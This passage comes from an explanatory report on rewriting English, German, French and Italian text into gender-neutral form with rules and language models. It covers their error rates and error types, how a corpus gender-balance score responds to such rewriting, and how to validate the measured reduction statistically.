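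German readers still preferred the network's output to the original. Amrhein and colleagues asked 294 volunteers, recruited through groups that oppose gender discrimination, to rate paragraphs from 1 (not gender-fair) to 5. The originals averaged 1.79, the network's versions 2.93 and a human editor's versions 3.98. About two-thirds of the volunteers disagreed that an error-free text in the generic masculine is better than a gender-fair one with errors. Volunteers recruited this way may forgive errors that would still harm a training corpus.

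Unlike the neutral "they" in English, which marks no gender, the German forms also explicitly include all genders, so a count of female terms could go up or down depending on whether the word list includes the new forms.

### Rewriting with large language models

A large language model can rewrite text from an instruction and perhaps a few examples, without training pairs. In *GATE X-E*, Rarrick, Naik and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-3.5 with the rules by Sun and colleagues. They used English translations from Turkish, Hungarian, Finnish and Persian in which only pronouns marked gender. They gave GPT-3.5 five examples and told it to replace gendered pronouns with singular "they" and change nothing else.

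| Source of the English sentences | Rules: sentences fully correct | Rules: word error rate | GPT-3.5: sentences fully correct | GPT-3.5: word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish | 96.2% | 0.53% | 98.9% | 0.44% |
| Hungarian | 96.1% | 0.53% | 97.0% | 1.20% |
| Finnish | 95.2% | 0.62% | 96.8% | 1.54% |
| Persian | 94.4% | 0.65% | 97.8% | 1.01% |

GPT-3.5 got more sentences completely right in every row, but it also got more words wrong in three of the four. When the rules fail on a sentence, they usually get only one word wrong. When GPT-3.5 failed, it often rephrased the sentence or answered "None", as though there were nothing to change. Without examples in the prompt, it made 169 errors, including 73 changes unrelated to gender and 41 answers of "None".

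Rarrick and colleagues also tried GPT-4 on a harder task, which required it to consult the original sentence and keep the gendered wording for anyone whose gender was stated there. Its neutral versions exactly matched the expected ones for 96% to 99% of the sentences with only gendered pronouns and 45% to 76% of those with gendered nouns, depending on the source language and the genders in the original translation. Some of the mismatches were acceptable alternatives, such as a different neutral title for "Mr. President".

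French gives a clearer warning against relying on an instruction alone. The rules in *GeNRe* replace masculine plurals with collective nouns, so that "les soldats" (the soldiers) becomes "l'armée" (the army). Doyen and Todirascu, who wrote the rules, compared them with Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 model from Anthropic. On 250 Wikipedia sentences, the word error rates were:

| Program | Word error rate |
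|---|---|
| No rewriting | 12.61% |
| Rules | 4.03% |
| Claude 3 Opus, told only to use collective nouns | 13.87% |
| Claude 3 Opus, given the collective noun to use | 4.70% |

The model's output with only a general instruction differed more from the hand-written version than the unedited text did. Some of the difference may be reasonable rewording that the measure counts as error. But the model also invented collective nouns or used unsuitable ones, and a dictionary of 315 entries removed most of the problem.

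Work from 2025 has concentrated on Italian, where almost every word in a sentence can carry gender. To neutralise "Tutti i senatori sono stati informati" (all the senators have been informed), a writer has to recast it, for example as "every member of the Senate has received the information". Piergentili, Savoldi and colleagues (2025), in *Gender-Neutral Rewriting in Italian*, tested models from 4 billion to 70 billion parameters, together with GPT-4.1, on 750 sentences. They measured two things:

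- Neutrality is the percentage of rewritten sentences in which GPT-4o, acting as a judge, found no gendered reference to a person.
- Preserved meaning is a similarity score between the original and the rewritten sentence. Rewrites by human experts averaged 0.933, and the team took 0.879, one standard deviation lower, as the bottom of the human range.

The openly available language models did better than the only earlier program built for Italian. Smaller models that the team fine-tuned matched or exceeded the best of them. The team reports a trade-off between neutrality and preserved meaning when it selected the fine-tuning data for similarity. In *Fine-Tuning vs Prompting Techniques for Gender-Fair Rewriting of Machine Translations* (Mainardi, Garcea and Barrón-Cedeño, 2025), small models did well after fine-tuning on little data, and large ones needed examples in the prompt.

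Model size seems to matter more than training in the language. In *CALAMITA*, a community test of Italian models presented in *Challenging the Abilities of Large Language Models in Italian* (2025), the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 rephrased sentences fairly well, while Minerva, a 7-billion-parameter model trained from scratch on Italian, mostly kept the masculine forms. But some of Llama's rewrites were pairs such as "le candidate e i candidati" (the female and male candidates). A pair is fair to both groups, but it adds a female mention where neutralisation would have removed a male one. Anyone who uses a language model to prepare a corpus for counting has to rule out pairs explicitly, as Piergentili and colleagues did in their longer prompt.

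Savoldi, Negri and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap in translation. In *Mind the Inclusivity Gap*, they report that models translating from English into Spanish, German, Italian and Greek could tell when neutral wording was appropriate but did not produce it consistently.

Published figures on cost are scarce. Rarrick and colleagues tested the cheaper GPT-3.5 because they considered GPT-4 expensive to run, but they give no price. The amount of work is easier to estimate. To rewrite the whole Small Heap, a model would have to read 50 million tokens, write about as many, and reread the instructions with every request. Sending it only the roughly 510,000 sentences that contain a listed gendered term would avoid much of this work and protect the other sentences from accidental changes.

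A model can also identify what to change while a simple program makes the edits, as in the medical study by Schaefer and Roberts. This design uses the model's ability to interpret context but prevents it from rephrasing anything.

Most of these results come from older models. Current models would probably make fewer mistakes, though the mistakes would likely be of the same kinds.

### Four kinds of error

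| Error | Original | After rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Missed term | "He has no capacity to be a teacher." | "None" (GPT-3.5 saw nothing to change) |
| Wrong grammar | "She sings in the shower and dances…" | "They sing in the shower and dances…" |
| Lost reference | "She gave her her umbrella." | "They gave them their umbrella." |
| Altered fact | "the critical tone your House has adopted" | "the critical tone their House has adopted" |

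**Missed terms** leave a male or female mention in the corpus. Sometimes the program fails to recognise a word, but more often the word is not on its list. The 692-pair catalogue covers nouns with gender-marking affixes, so it excludes "wife" and "son". Word error rates can hide such omissions, because leaving "wife" in place does not count as an error if the hand-written version also keeps it. A rate near zero means that the program did what its designers intended, but the text may still contain many gendered terms.

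Wrong grammar was the most common fault of the NeuTral Rewriter's rules. Of their 88 errors on the three test sets, 36 were verbs that did not agree with "they", and 15 came from choosing the wrong form of a pronoun, such as "them" for "their". The grammar checker also made unrelated changes, such as correcting "cause" to "because".

The 500 subtitle lines contained 24 errors, and the 500 Reddit sentences contained 43. At the same rates, the Small Heap's 510,000 sentences with gendered terms would contain between 24,000 and 44,000 errors. This estimate is rough, because the test sets contain an unusually large share of difficult pronouns, while web and news sentences tend to be longer. Errors such as "they sings" hardly affect the count of male and female mentions, since they contain no gendered term, but they could affect a model that learns its grammar from the text.

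Sun and colleagues found more mistakes in feminine sentences than in masculine ones, partly because "her" is harder to resolve than "his". Rewritten sentences about women may therefore be in slightly worse English.

In languages with gendered endings, a program can also mistakenly neutralise a word that does not refer to a person. Mainardi and colleagues measured this error separately in Italian, using the schwa (ə), a letter that some writers substitute for the masculine or feminine ending. They recorded how often a model attached it to the wrong word.

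**Lost reference** occurs even when a program makes no errors. In the test by Rarrick and colleagues, "They gave them their umbrella" is a correct neutral version, but it no longer shows how many people were involved. WinoBias+ contains sentences such as "The laborer handed the application to the editor because she wanted the job." After rewriting, "they" could mean the labourer, the editor or both. The neural NeuTral Rewriter has an error rate of 0.00% on this test set because all such ambiguous rewrites are scored as correct.

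Sun and colleagues avoided the difficulty by leaving out sentences about more than one person, but news and biographies contain many such sentences. The NeuTral Rewriter also works on one sentence at a time and cannot neutralise references to one person while leaving references to another unchanged, so it cannot do most forms of selective rewriting.

**Altered facts** are mainly a risk with language models. In the table, GPT-3.5 changed "your" to "their", although "your" has no gender, and so attributed the critical tone to a different House. It also shortened "In this respect I believe that they have been very successful" to a statement that they had been successful, which turned an opinion into a fact. Claude 3 Opus changed a king's debt to the merchants of Lübeck into a debt to "le négoce" (trade or business). Rules can also alter facts, as when the French rules changed a vehicle destroyed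 by Nigerian soldiers into one destroyed by the Nigerian army.

Some projects deliberately change what a sentence claims. In *From Pink and Blue to a Rainbow Hue!*, Singh, Ghosh and colleagues had three annotators rewrite 5,230 sexist sentences. "Women can't park" became "Some individuals struggle with parking," which no longer records what the writer said about women. The annotators rated how much of the original meaning their colleagues' versions kept, giving an average of 3.96 out of 5. Such rewriting may suit a tool for moderating online comments. In a corpus, it would remove a female mention and a stereotype at once, so a researcher could not tell how much of the effect came from neutral wording.

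Tests of preserved meaning are often too lenient to catch these changes. *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* (2026) asked people whether a rewritten sentence kept the core meaning and whether it expressed the intended gender. Its guidelines accept minor additions and omissions, and count "She felt motivated after the woman-to-woman seminar" as equivalent to a sentence that doesn't mention who attended the seminar. Similarity scores have the same weakness, because two long sentences that differ only in "your" and "their" are almost identical word for word. For a corpus, a stricter check is to list every word that changed and flag any change outside the gendered terms, their replacements and the verbs that agree with them.

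## Counting again: what changes and why balance is not reached

Görge and colleagues counted the gendered terms in Small Heap Neutral and found fewer mentions of both men and women than in the Small Heap, but men were still mentioned more often than women. The DR score fell by about a third, from 0.216 to 0.145.

With two groups and a male majority, the male share is one half plus the score, so both scores convert directly into shares and ratios:

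| Measure | Small Heap | Small Heap Neutral |
|---|---|---|
| DR score | 0.216 | 0.145 |
| Male share of mentions | 71.6% | 64.5% |
| Female share of mentions | 28.4% | 35.5% |
| Male mentions per female mention | 2.5 | 1.8 |

Female terms such as "she" and "wife" appear less often in the rewritten corpus than in the original, but their share of all gendered terms rose by seven percentage points.

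The scores also set an upper limit on the new counts. The Small Heap had 235,461 female mentions, and its neutral version has fewer. The neutral version has 1.8 male mentions for each female one, so it must have fewer than about 428,000 male mentions. The rewrite therefore removed at least 164,000 of the original 592,243 male mentions, or 28%. The gap between male and female mentions shrank by at least 46%, which is more than the fall in the score.

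Görge and colleagues concluded that the DR score captures the effect of neutralising. But a competent gender-neutral rewrite can leave the score unchanged or raise it, depending on which terms the rewriter removes.

### How retention rates change the score

A group's retention rate is the fraction of its mentions that remain after rewriting. Suppose that a corpus has M male and F female mentions, and that a rewriter keeps a fraction a of the male ones and a fraction b of the female ones. The new ratio of male to female mentions is

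(a × M) / (b × F) = (a / b) × (M / F)

The new ratio is the old one multiplied by a / b, the male retention rate divided by the female one. If the two rates are equal, a / b is 1 and the ratio does not change, however many mentions the rewriter removes.

The two published scores are enough to work out a / b for the Small Heap:

1. Before rewriting, the ratio was 592,243 / 235,461 = 2.515.
2. After rewriting, it was 0.645 / 0.355 = 1.817.
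3. Dividing the second by the first gives 1.817 / 2.515 = 0.72.

The male retention rate was therefore about 0.72 times the female one. If the rewriter kept half of the female mentions, for example, it kept about 36% of the male ones. Equal counts would have required a much larger difference. The new ratio would have had to be 1, so a / b would have had to be 1 / 2.515, or about 0.40. The table shows the score that the Small Heap would have with other values:

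| Male retention rate divided by female retention rate | DR score | Majority |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.216 | Male |
| 0.90 | 0.194 | Male |
| 0.72 (the actual value) | 0.145 | Male |
| 0.60 | 0.101 | Male |
| 0.50 | 0.057 | Male |
| 0.40 | 0 | Neither |
| 0.20 | 0.165 | Female |

The last row shows that a rewriter can also overshoot balance. If it kept male mentions at only a fifth of the rate at which it kept female ones, women would have two-thirds of the remaining mentions, and the score would be higher than the one Görge and colleagues measured.

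### The final score depends on what the rewriter leaves

The retention rates show how far the balance moved, but not why. For that, it helps to divide the original mentions into those that the rewriter removed and those that it kept. If w is the fraction it removed, then

old male share = w × (male share of removed mentions) + (1 − w) × (male share of kept mentions)

The old male share is a weighted average, so it lies between the other two shares. In the Small Heap, the old share was 71.6% and the share among the kept mentions was 64.5%. More than 71.6% of the removed mentions must therefore have been male. How much more depends on how many mentions the rewriter removed. The table works through three possibilities, all of which give a score of 0.145:

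| Female mentions kept | Male mentions kept | All mentions removed | Male share of removed mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% (212,000) | 65% (385,000) | 28% | 90% |
| 60% (141,000) | 43% (257,000) | 52% | 78% |
| 30% (71,000) | 22% (128,000) | 76% | 74% |

If the rewriter removed only a few mentions, almost all of them must have been male for the score to fall this much, but if it removed three-quarters of all mentions, a slight tilt towards removing male terms would have been enough. The true figures are probably closer to the second or third row than to the first, because most of the counted mentions are pronouns and the rewriter was designed to replace all of them.

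The new score is the imbalance among the gendered terms that the rewriter left in the corpus. Once "he" and "she" are gone, their earlier frequency and imbalance no longer affect the score. If the other gendered terms are 64.5% male, the score after removing every gendered pronoun will be 0.145, whether the pronouns were 70% or 95% male.

### When neutralising raises the score

If the terms that remain are more unequal than the corpus was as a whole, the score goes up. Suppose that a small corpus contains only four gendered terms and that a rewriter replaces the pronouns:

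| | he | she | man | woman | Male share | DR score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 60 | 40 | 30 | 10 | 64.3% | 0.143 |
| After | 0 | 0 | 30 | 10 | 75.0% | 0.250 |

The rewriter made no mistakes. It removed 60 male mentions and 40 female ones, which halved the gap between the groups from 40 to 20. The score still rose because the removed pronouns were only 60% male, while the remaining nouns were more heavily male. Overall, the rewriter kept a third of the male mentions but only a fifth of the female ones.

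Removing pronouns therefore lowers the score only if they are more skewed towards men than the corpus's other gendered terms are. Pronoun ratios vary widely between corpora. *ROBBIE* (2023), a study of bias in language models, found that more documents usually contained a form of "he" than a form of "she". In HackerNews, a collection of posts about technology, 3.78 times as many did. *ROBBIE* also cites figures for the training data of PaLM, Google's 2022 language model, where 30% of the texts contained "he" or "him" and 14% contained female pronouns, a ratio of about 2.1.

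The Small Heap's overall ratio of 2.5 lies between these two. If the ratio among its pronouns had been 2.1, removing them would have made the score worse. The comparison is only rough, because *ROBBIE* counted documents, so a biography with fifty uses of "he" counts once. But it shows that the improvement in the Small Heap was not guaranteed.

The balance can shift even more in a single sentence. *Transforming Dutch* (2024), a study of how well programs handle gender-neutral pronouns in Dutch, includes a sentence that means "After his recovery he finds his wife and his mother back in Folkestone." The English sentence has four male mentions, all pronouns, and two female ones, "wife" and "mother". A program that changed only the pronouns would remove all four male mentions and keep both female ones. The male share would drop from 67% to zero, and the score would rise from 0.167 to its maximum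 of 0.5.

Some corpora have a female majority before rewriting. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, counted gendered nouns and pronouns in about 2.1 million instructions and responses used to fine-tune OLMo 3, an open language model. They found a female surplus of 7.7%. If this means 7.7% more female than male words, the DR score is about 0.02, which is close to balance. If a rewriter kept male terms at 0.72 times the rate at which it kept female terms, as in the Small Heap, the female majority would grow and the score would rise to about 0.10.

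Limiting the rewrite to occupations might not help with that corpus. Gadhia and colleagues also had a program label the gender associated with each mention of 15 occupations, and for most of the occupations, most labels were male. Neutralising only the terms tied to those jobs would probably remove more male mentions than female ones, which would weaken a stereotyped association but widen the female lead in the overall count.

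A text can get the worst possible score, 0.5, while revealing less about anyone's gender. *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters* (2026) describes a study that needed letters without explicit signs of the candidate's gender. The researchers considered neutral words such as "they" but feared that these would disrupt the grammar. Instead, they changed every male term on their list to its female counterpart, including words such as "father" and "fraternity". All candidates then appeared as women, so the pronouns no longer distinguished them, but the letters would score 0.5 if counted with the same list.

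### What can remain in Small Heap Neutral

Görge and colleagues did not break down the remaining mentions by term, so any explanation of why mentions of men outnumber mentions of women in Small Heap Neutral is an inference. But the rewriter's lists and the counting list show which terms could have survived the rewriting.

The two lists overlap little. The tables published by Vanmassenhove and colleagues give neutral replacements for both words in only 13 of the 142 pairs on the counting list. Five are pronoun pairs, such as "he" and "she", and eight are noun pairs, such as "policeman" and "policewoman". The catalogue that Bartl and Leavy added covers some further pairs, such as "nobleman" and "noblewoman", but more than 100 pairs contain no word with a replacement in either source. The rewriter also changes "fireman", "salesman", "freshman" and "mankind", none of which is on the counting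 list, so these edits have no effect on the score.

The overlap looks small because it treats all pairs alike, while the five pronoun pairs account for a large part of all mentions. The remaining male and female mentions could come from several sources:

| What can remain | Example | Why it remains |
|---|---|---|
| Family words | "wife", "son", "uncle" | They are not on the replacement lists |
| "Man", "woman" and their plurals | "a man in the crowd" | The lists cover only compounds and a few phrases |
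| Titles and ranks | "Mr", "king", "duchess" | Most are not on the replacement lists |
| Terms inside names | "Dallas Cowboys" | Bartl and Leavy left names unchanged |
| Missed terms | A pronoun in a misspelled word | The program did not recognise it |
| Miscounted words | "prior to the meeting" | The word is on the counting list but does not refer to a man |

Family words make up about a third of the pairs on the counting list. Rewriters for English usually leave them alone because a neutral version can lose information. The Dutch study, however, replaced "wife" with the word for "person" and "mother" with the word for "parent". "Parent" keeps the relationship, but readers can't tell from "their person" that the two are married.

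"Man" can also remain where it means people in general. The rewriter changes a few fixed phrases, such as "average man" and "best man for the job", but a sentence such as "Man has always feared the dark" would keep its "man", and a simple count would treat it as a male mention. *Crossing the Gender Binary* avoided this by labelling the sense of each use of "man" and "men" in its fiction collections and setting aside the general ones. The rewriter also turns "man and wife" into "husband and wife", which is more even-handed but still contains one male and one female mention.

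Rewriting titles may also tilt the count towards men. Vanmassenhove and colleagues mention rewriting "Mrs" and "Miss", which reveal whether a woman is married, but not "Mr". Their tables do not show the replacements. If the program uses "Ms", a "Mrs" still counts as a female mention and a "Miss" becomes one, since "Ms" is on the counting list and "Miss" is not. Whatever the replacement, every "Mr" stays, which could leave many male mentions in news articles that refer to people by title and surname.

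Some replacements, such as "actor" for "actress", turn female mentions into male ones. The published noun list also changes "waitress" to "waiter", but Bartl and Leavy give "server", so they seem to have used a different version of at least that entry. These replacements probably have little effect on the score. If Small Heap Neutral has about 400,000 mentions, as in the second row of the retention table, 2,000 such changes would raise the score by 0.005.

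Words from other languages can also be miscounted. Belem and colleagues found that 66% of the words in the Pile occur near "he" at least once, compared with 44% for "she". They suggest that Spanish text may contribute to the difference, because "he" is also a form of the Spanish verb for "have". Even a corpus meant to be English can contain some Spanish, and a program that only matches spelling would count each Spanish "he" as a male pronoun.

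Nouns for people and relatives are unlikely to explain the whole male majority. Muller and colleagues found that these nouns were nearly balanced on English web pages and that news had only 1.2 masculine ones for each feminine one. Small Heap Neutral, which is mostly web pages and news, has 1.8 male mentions for each female one. If its family words and its uses of "man" and "woman" are split similarly, something else must be adding male mentions, plausibly titles, ranks, names and miscounted words. Of the miscounted words, "don" could add the most if the program found it in "don't", which is much more common than "prior" or "god".

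This evidence is weak because the two teams used different texts and lists. Counting each term in both versions of the corpus would settle the matter by showing whether any pronouns remained, how far male terms outnumber female ones within each kind of noun, and how much of the male majority consists of words that do not refer to men.

### Why a more thorough rewriter may not come closer to balance

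It is tempting to conclude that the rewriter stopped too early and that a longer list of replacements would have brought the score closer to zero. But extending the list to another kind of term helps only if that kind is more male than the gendered terms still in the corpus. The table follows an invented corpus with 1,000 mentions as an editor removes one kind of term after another:

| Terms removed at this step | Male and female mentions removed | Male mentions left | Female mentions left | DR score |
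|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 and 0 | 670 | 330 | 0.170 |
| Pronouns | 420 and 140 | 250 | 190 | 0.068 |
| Job titles | 40 and 10 | 210 | 180 | 0.038 |
| Family words | 60 and 90 | 150 | 90 | 0.125 |
| "Man", "woman" and their plurals | 70 and 60 | 80 | 30 | 0.227 |
| Courtesy titles | 80 and 30 | 0 | 0 | Undefined |

The corpus comes closest to balance after the second step. Removing the family words then more than triples the score, because most of them are female and had been offsetting the male surplus elsewhere. Removing "man" and "woman" raises the score again, although that step takes out slightly more male than female mentions. By then, the only gendered terms left are courtesy titles such as "Mr" and "Mrs", and 73% of them are male. The corpus now has the highest score in the table, even though it contains only 110 gendered terms.

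The final step removes every listed term, so no score can be computed. When only a few terms remain, the score is unstable. If a rewriter missed only four terms, three male and one female, the score would be 0.25. A nearly perfect rewriter can therefore get a worse score than one that removes only half the terms.

A thorough rewrite is easier to recognise if researchers also count neutral terms. *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* does this for model-written text, using lists of 139 masculine, 127 feminine and 112 neutral terms. The neutral list includes pronouns and words such as "person" and "child". In the example with "he", "she", "man" and "woman", the three counts would show male mentions falling from 90 to 30, female mentions falling from 50 to 10, and neutral mentions rising from zero to 100. The DR score for women and men would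 show only a rise from 0.143 to 0.250. However, neutral counts can be hard to interpret because many uses of "they" and "people" refer to groups and are unrelated to the rewrite.

Rewriting less does not solve the problem either. In their embedding study, Bartl and Leavy suggest that future work could change only a percentage of the pronouns, so that a model still learns "he" and "she". If the percentage is the same for both pronouns, the score will fall between the original score and that of a full rewrite. Suppose the full rewrite of the Small Heap kept 60% of the female mentions and 43% of the male ones. Making a random half of the same changes would then give a score of about 0.193, compared with 0.145 for making all of them.

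An editor could force the counts to match by neutralising men and women at different rates. In the Small Heap, this would mean keeping every female mention and neutralising 60% of the male ones. The score would be zero, but the text would have a new bias. Women would always be "she" while many men would be "they", so a model trained on the corpus could learn that "they" usually refers to a man. Gender swapping avoids this problem because it adds female mentions.

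## Showing that the measured reduction is real

Görge and colleagues compared the Small Heap with its neutral version to test their score, not the rewriting. They assumed that neutralising had reduced gender bias and checked whether the score would fall. It fell from 0.216 to 0.145, and they concluded that the score is suitable for detecting bias and guiding its removal.

### Testing a measure on a known change

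A common way to validate a measure is to test it on a change of known size. For text, Kilgarriff proposed "known-similarity corpora" in 2001, made by mixing two sources in fixed proportions. *Measuring the Measuring Tools* (2022) uses them to judge measures of how alike two text collections are. In a series of six corpora, the share of text from one source falls from 100% to 0% in steps of 20 percentage points, and the rest comes from the other source. A good measure should score neighbouring corpora as more alike than distant ones.

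Görge and colleagues had only the two ends of such a series, the Small Heap and Small Heap Neutral. Mixing documents from the two would supply the points in between. If the rewriter kept 60% of the female mentions and 43% of the male ones, raising the rewritten part from 0% to 100% in steps of 20 points should lower the score from 0.216 to 0.208, 0.198, 0.186, 0.169 and 0.145. The fall speeds up because fewer mentions remain at each step, so each further removal shifts the shares more.

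Even the full series would mainly test arithmetic, since the score follows directly from the counts. To test the counts, which are the part that can go wrong, two people could mark every word that refers to a woman or a man in a few hundred sentences, and researchers could compare these marks with the program's results. This would expose words that the program wrongly counts as mentions, such as "prior" in "prior to the meeting".

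### Why the same result cannot prove that the rewriting worked

Görge and colleagues tested the score by assuming that the rewriting had reduced bias. A researcher who cites the lower score as evidence that the rewriting reduced bias must assume that the score is sound. Both assumptions may be reasonable, but using one result to support both would be circular.

The reduction was also less certain beforehand than the word "known" suggests. Bartl and Leavy wanted to remove needlessly gendered wording, and nobody knew how this would affect the balance between mentions of women and men. Even a faultless rewrite can raise the score, so Görge and colleagues could not have told from a rise alone whether the rewriter had failed, the score had failed, or both had worked. Passing this test is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if a rise had clearly meant failure.

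Without either assumption, the counts show only that a program found fewer listed terms for both groups after the rewrite, and that a smaller share of those terms were male. Showing that correct neutral edits caused these changes requires evidence that does not depend on the score.

### A procedure for the comparison

Researchers can gather that evidence in seven steps:

1. Fix the word list and the reference shares before rewriting. Otherwise it is tempting to choose the list that gives the largest fall. Görge and colleagues selected their terms partly by frequency in the original Small Heap, which is harmless. Selecting them by frequency in the rewritten version could have favoured whatever terms the rewriter happened to miss.
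2. Count with a list that does not come from the rewriter's. A program that replaces every word on a list brings the count for that list to zero, even if the text is still full of other gendered words. Bartl and Leavy suggest that their 692 pairs could serve both for replacing gendered words and for assessing gender skew in corpora. Either use is sound, but doing both on one corpus would guarantee a good result. Görge and colleagues compiled their list separately.
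3. Report both counts, the group in the majority and the score, because the score alone shows neither how many mentions remain nor which group has more.
4. Break the change down by term. Most of it should come from words that the rewriter is meant to replace. If "king" or "uncle" also became much rarer, the program probably lost text.
5. Count neutral terms as well. If the rewriter removed 70,000 gendered terms, the number of neutral terms should rise by roughly 70,000. A much smaller rise suggests that the program deleted words or used replacements that the neutral list lacks. Ordinary uses of "they" and "people" appear in both versions, so they do not affect the difference.
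6. Have at least two people check a random sample of rewrites. The sample should include changed sentences, to find bad edits, and unchanged sentences with gendered terms, to find missed ones. If 80 of 100 edits are correct, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 71% to 87%. With 320 of 400 correct, the range narrows to 76% to 84%.
7. Compare the result with a rewrite that leaves gender alone. Researchers can run the same program with its gender replacements switched off, or tell a language model to copy-edit the text without touching gendered words. Any change in the score of this control version comes from the processing.

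The control matters because small technical differences can greatly change the counts. For example, if only one version of a corpus splits "don't" into "don" and "t", only that version will contain false mentions of "don". Researchers who fine-tune models on neutralised text need a control for a similar reason.

Görge and colleagues reported both counts and the direction for the Small Heap, but not a breakdown by term, a neutral count or a control rewrite. One team member checked samples of 100 sentences from the team's own gender-swapping methods, but nobody has published an error rate for Small Heap Neutral.

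### How uncertain the male share is

Görge and colleagues counted every listed term, so sampling error does not affect the finding that the second corpus has a lower score than the first. Uncertainty arises in predicting how the rewriter would affect other text of the same kind. *Assessing Keyness using Permutation Tests* (2023) explains that statistical tests treat a corpus as a sample from a larger and often imaginary set of texts, such as all those a newspaper could have published in a given year.

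The simplest measure of this uncertainty is the standard error of the male share. With p as the male share and n as the number of mentions, it is

√(p × (1 − p) / n) = √(0.7155 × 0.2845 / 827,704) ≈ 0.0005

A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way, here from 71.5% to 71.6%. The DR score has the same standard error because it is the male share minus one half.

This figure is too small because the formula assumes that mentions are independent, when in fact they cluster in documents. Once an article has referred to the mayor as "he", the next pronoun is likely to be "he" too. *Variation of word frequencies in Russian literary texts* (2015) describes a related pattern called burstiness, in which a rare word that has occurred once in a document is more likely to occur there again than its average frequency would suggest. According to *Statistical laws in linguistics* (2015),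 word frequencies fluctuate much more than they would if words occurred independently, and more even than a model that includes burstiness predicts.

*Assessing Keyness using Permutation Tests* therefore considers it more reasonable to treat whole texts as the random sample. If, for example, each document in the Small Heap had 20 gendered mentions, all of the same gender, the 827,704 mentions would carry only as much information as about 41,000 independent ones. The standard error would be 0.0022, more than four times as large.

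### Resampling whole documents

Real documents vary in length and balance, so a single correction factor will not fit them all. Researchers can instead estimate the uncertainty by resampling, a method that statisticians call the bootstrap:

1. Record the male and female mentions in each document, before and after rewriting.
2. Draw documents at random until there are as many as in the corpus. The same document may come up more than once.
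3. Add up the counts for the drawn documents and calculate the male share before and after.
4. Repeat this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the changes in the male share form the interval.

Each draw uses the same documents for both versions, so differences in subject matter largely cancel out. The following corpus of five documents is invented:

| Document | Male and female mentions before | Male and female mentions after |
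|---|---|---|
| A | 40 and 2 | 8 and 2 |
| B | 3 and 12 | 2 and 4 |
| C | 6 and 5 | 3 and 3 |
| D | 10 and 1 | 4 and 1 |
| E | 1 and 10 | 1 and 4 |

The corpus itself and two possible draws give these results:

| Documents | Male share before | Male share after |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D, E (the corpus) | 66.7% | 56.3% |
| A, A, B, C, D | 81.8% | 67.6% |
| B, C, C, D, E | 44.1% | 46.4% |

Document A, perhaps a long biography of a man, largely decides the outcome. Without it, most mentions are of women, and rewriting slightly raises the male share. The simple formula would treat the 90 original mentions as independent and give a standard error of only 5 percentage points. Researchers should resample the male share rather than the DR score, because the DR score would hide the change of majority seen in the last draw.

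For the Small Heap, clustering is unlikely to matter much. The fall of 0.071 would be in serious doubt from chance only if the standard error were about 0.035, which is 70 times the simple estimate. The corpus would then carry no more information than about 170 independent mentions, which is implausible for 50 million tokens of web pages, news and Wikipedia. Systematic errors are a greater danger, and resampling cannot reveal them. Every resample would wrongly count "prior" as a male mention, so the interval could be narrow and still miss the true value.

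### A test that assumes independence

Chance is harder to rule out in smaller collections. Liu (2025), in *Gender Inequality in English Textbooks Around the World*, divided textbooks from 22 countries into segments of 100 characters and counted the segments containing a listed male or female word. Liu found 4,764 male segments and 3,740 female ones, a male share of 56%, and calculated that a split this uneven would have a probability of about 1 in 10²⁸ if each segment were equally likely to be male or female.

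This calculation treats every segment as independent. But a reading passage about a boy and his father can fill many segments in a row, and a segment that mentions both genders counts once for each. If the segments came in blocks of 19, roughly a page of text, with the same gender throughout each block, the result would no longer pass the 1% threshold that Liu used. The male majority may well be real, but the test makes it look far more certain than it is. Resampling whole chapters or books would give a better estimate of the uncertainty.

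A breakdown by term would help here too. Before counting, Liu removed stop words, which are very common words that many text programs ignore. The standard English list in the toolkit Liu used includes "he" and "she", so the program may have discarded most of the pronouns it was supposed to count.

### When the score is the target

A score can also improve because someone rewrote the text specifically to improve the score. An editor who has to lower the score of Small Heap Neutral, and knows which words the scoring program counts, could change "man" to "bloke" throughout. The score would fall because the list of Görge and colleagues contains "man" but not "bloke", but the text would mention men just as often as before. A rewriting program that generates several versions and keeps the one with the best score can exploit such gaps without anyone intending it.

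The risk that a measured reduction is not real is greater when researchers use the same score to choose the edits and to report the result. Small Heap Neutral does not have this problem, because Bartl and Leavy produced it more than a year before Görge and colleagues scored it, and they did not design it to equalise any counts.

*When Objectives and Evaluators Disagree* (Islam, 2026) examines this risk in a study of tone. Three language models had written persuasive messages about climate change for particular audiences. The messages in 660 pairs differed only in whether the audience was male or female, and those in another 1,980 pairs differed only in the audience's age group. A formula called the Persuasion Bias Index scored each message for agency, certainty and commands. The aim was to shrink the gap between the two scores in each pair.

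Islam tried three ways of doing so. In one, rules edited the words that affect the index. In another, a small language model rewrote messages, and Islam kept every rewrite. The last kept only rewrites that met limits on the gap and on how much the wording changed. Three other language models then rated each pair from 0 to 3 on how much the messages differed in assertiveness, certainty, pressure to act and warmth. Gemma and Olmo had taken no part in producing or choosing edits, while DeepSeek had selected edits in another part of the study. The table shows how the average rating changed for the gender pairs, with a plus sign meaning that the messages became more different:

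| Method | DeepSeek | Gemma | Olmo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | +0.115 | +0.053 | +0.063 |
| Language model, all rewrites | +0.104 | +0.090 | +0.103 |
| Language model, filtered rewrites | +0.035 | +0.033 | +0.046 |

The rules reduced the average gap in the index from 0.727 to 0.309, but all three raters rated the messages less alike than before. The other two methods had the same effect, and so did all three methods on the age pairs. The increases in difference were statistically significant in every case for Gemma and Olmo. One possible reason for the mismatch between the index and the ratings is that the index does not measure warmth, so edits could change the warmth of a message without affecting the index.

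### Whether other evaluators agreed

Improvements carried over better when DeepSeek had to approve each edit. In this version, the small model rewrote the message with the lower index score. The program accepted the rewrite only if DeepSeek rated the pair as more alike, the gap in the index did not grow by more than a small margin, and the wording stayed close to the original. DeepSeek's own ratings were therefore bound to improve, so Islam relied on Gemma and Olmo for the result. The table gives the change in their ratings with 95% intervals, and a minus sign means that the messages became more alike:

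| Pairs and rating | Gemma | Olmo |
|---|---|---|
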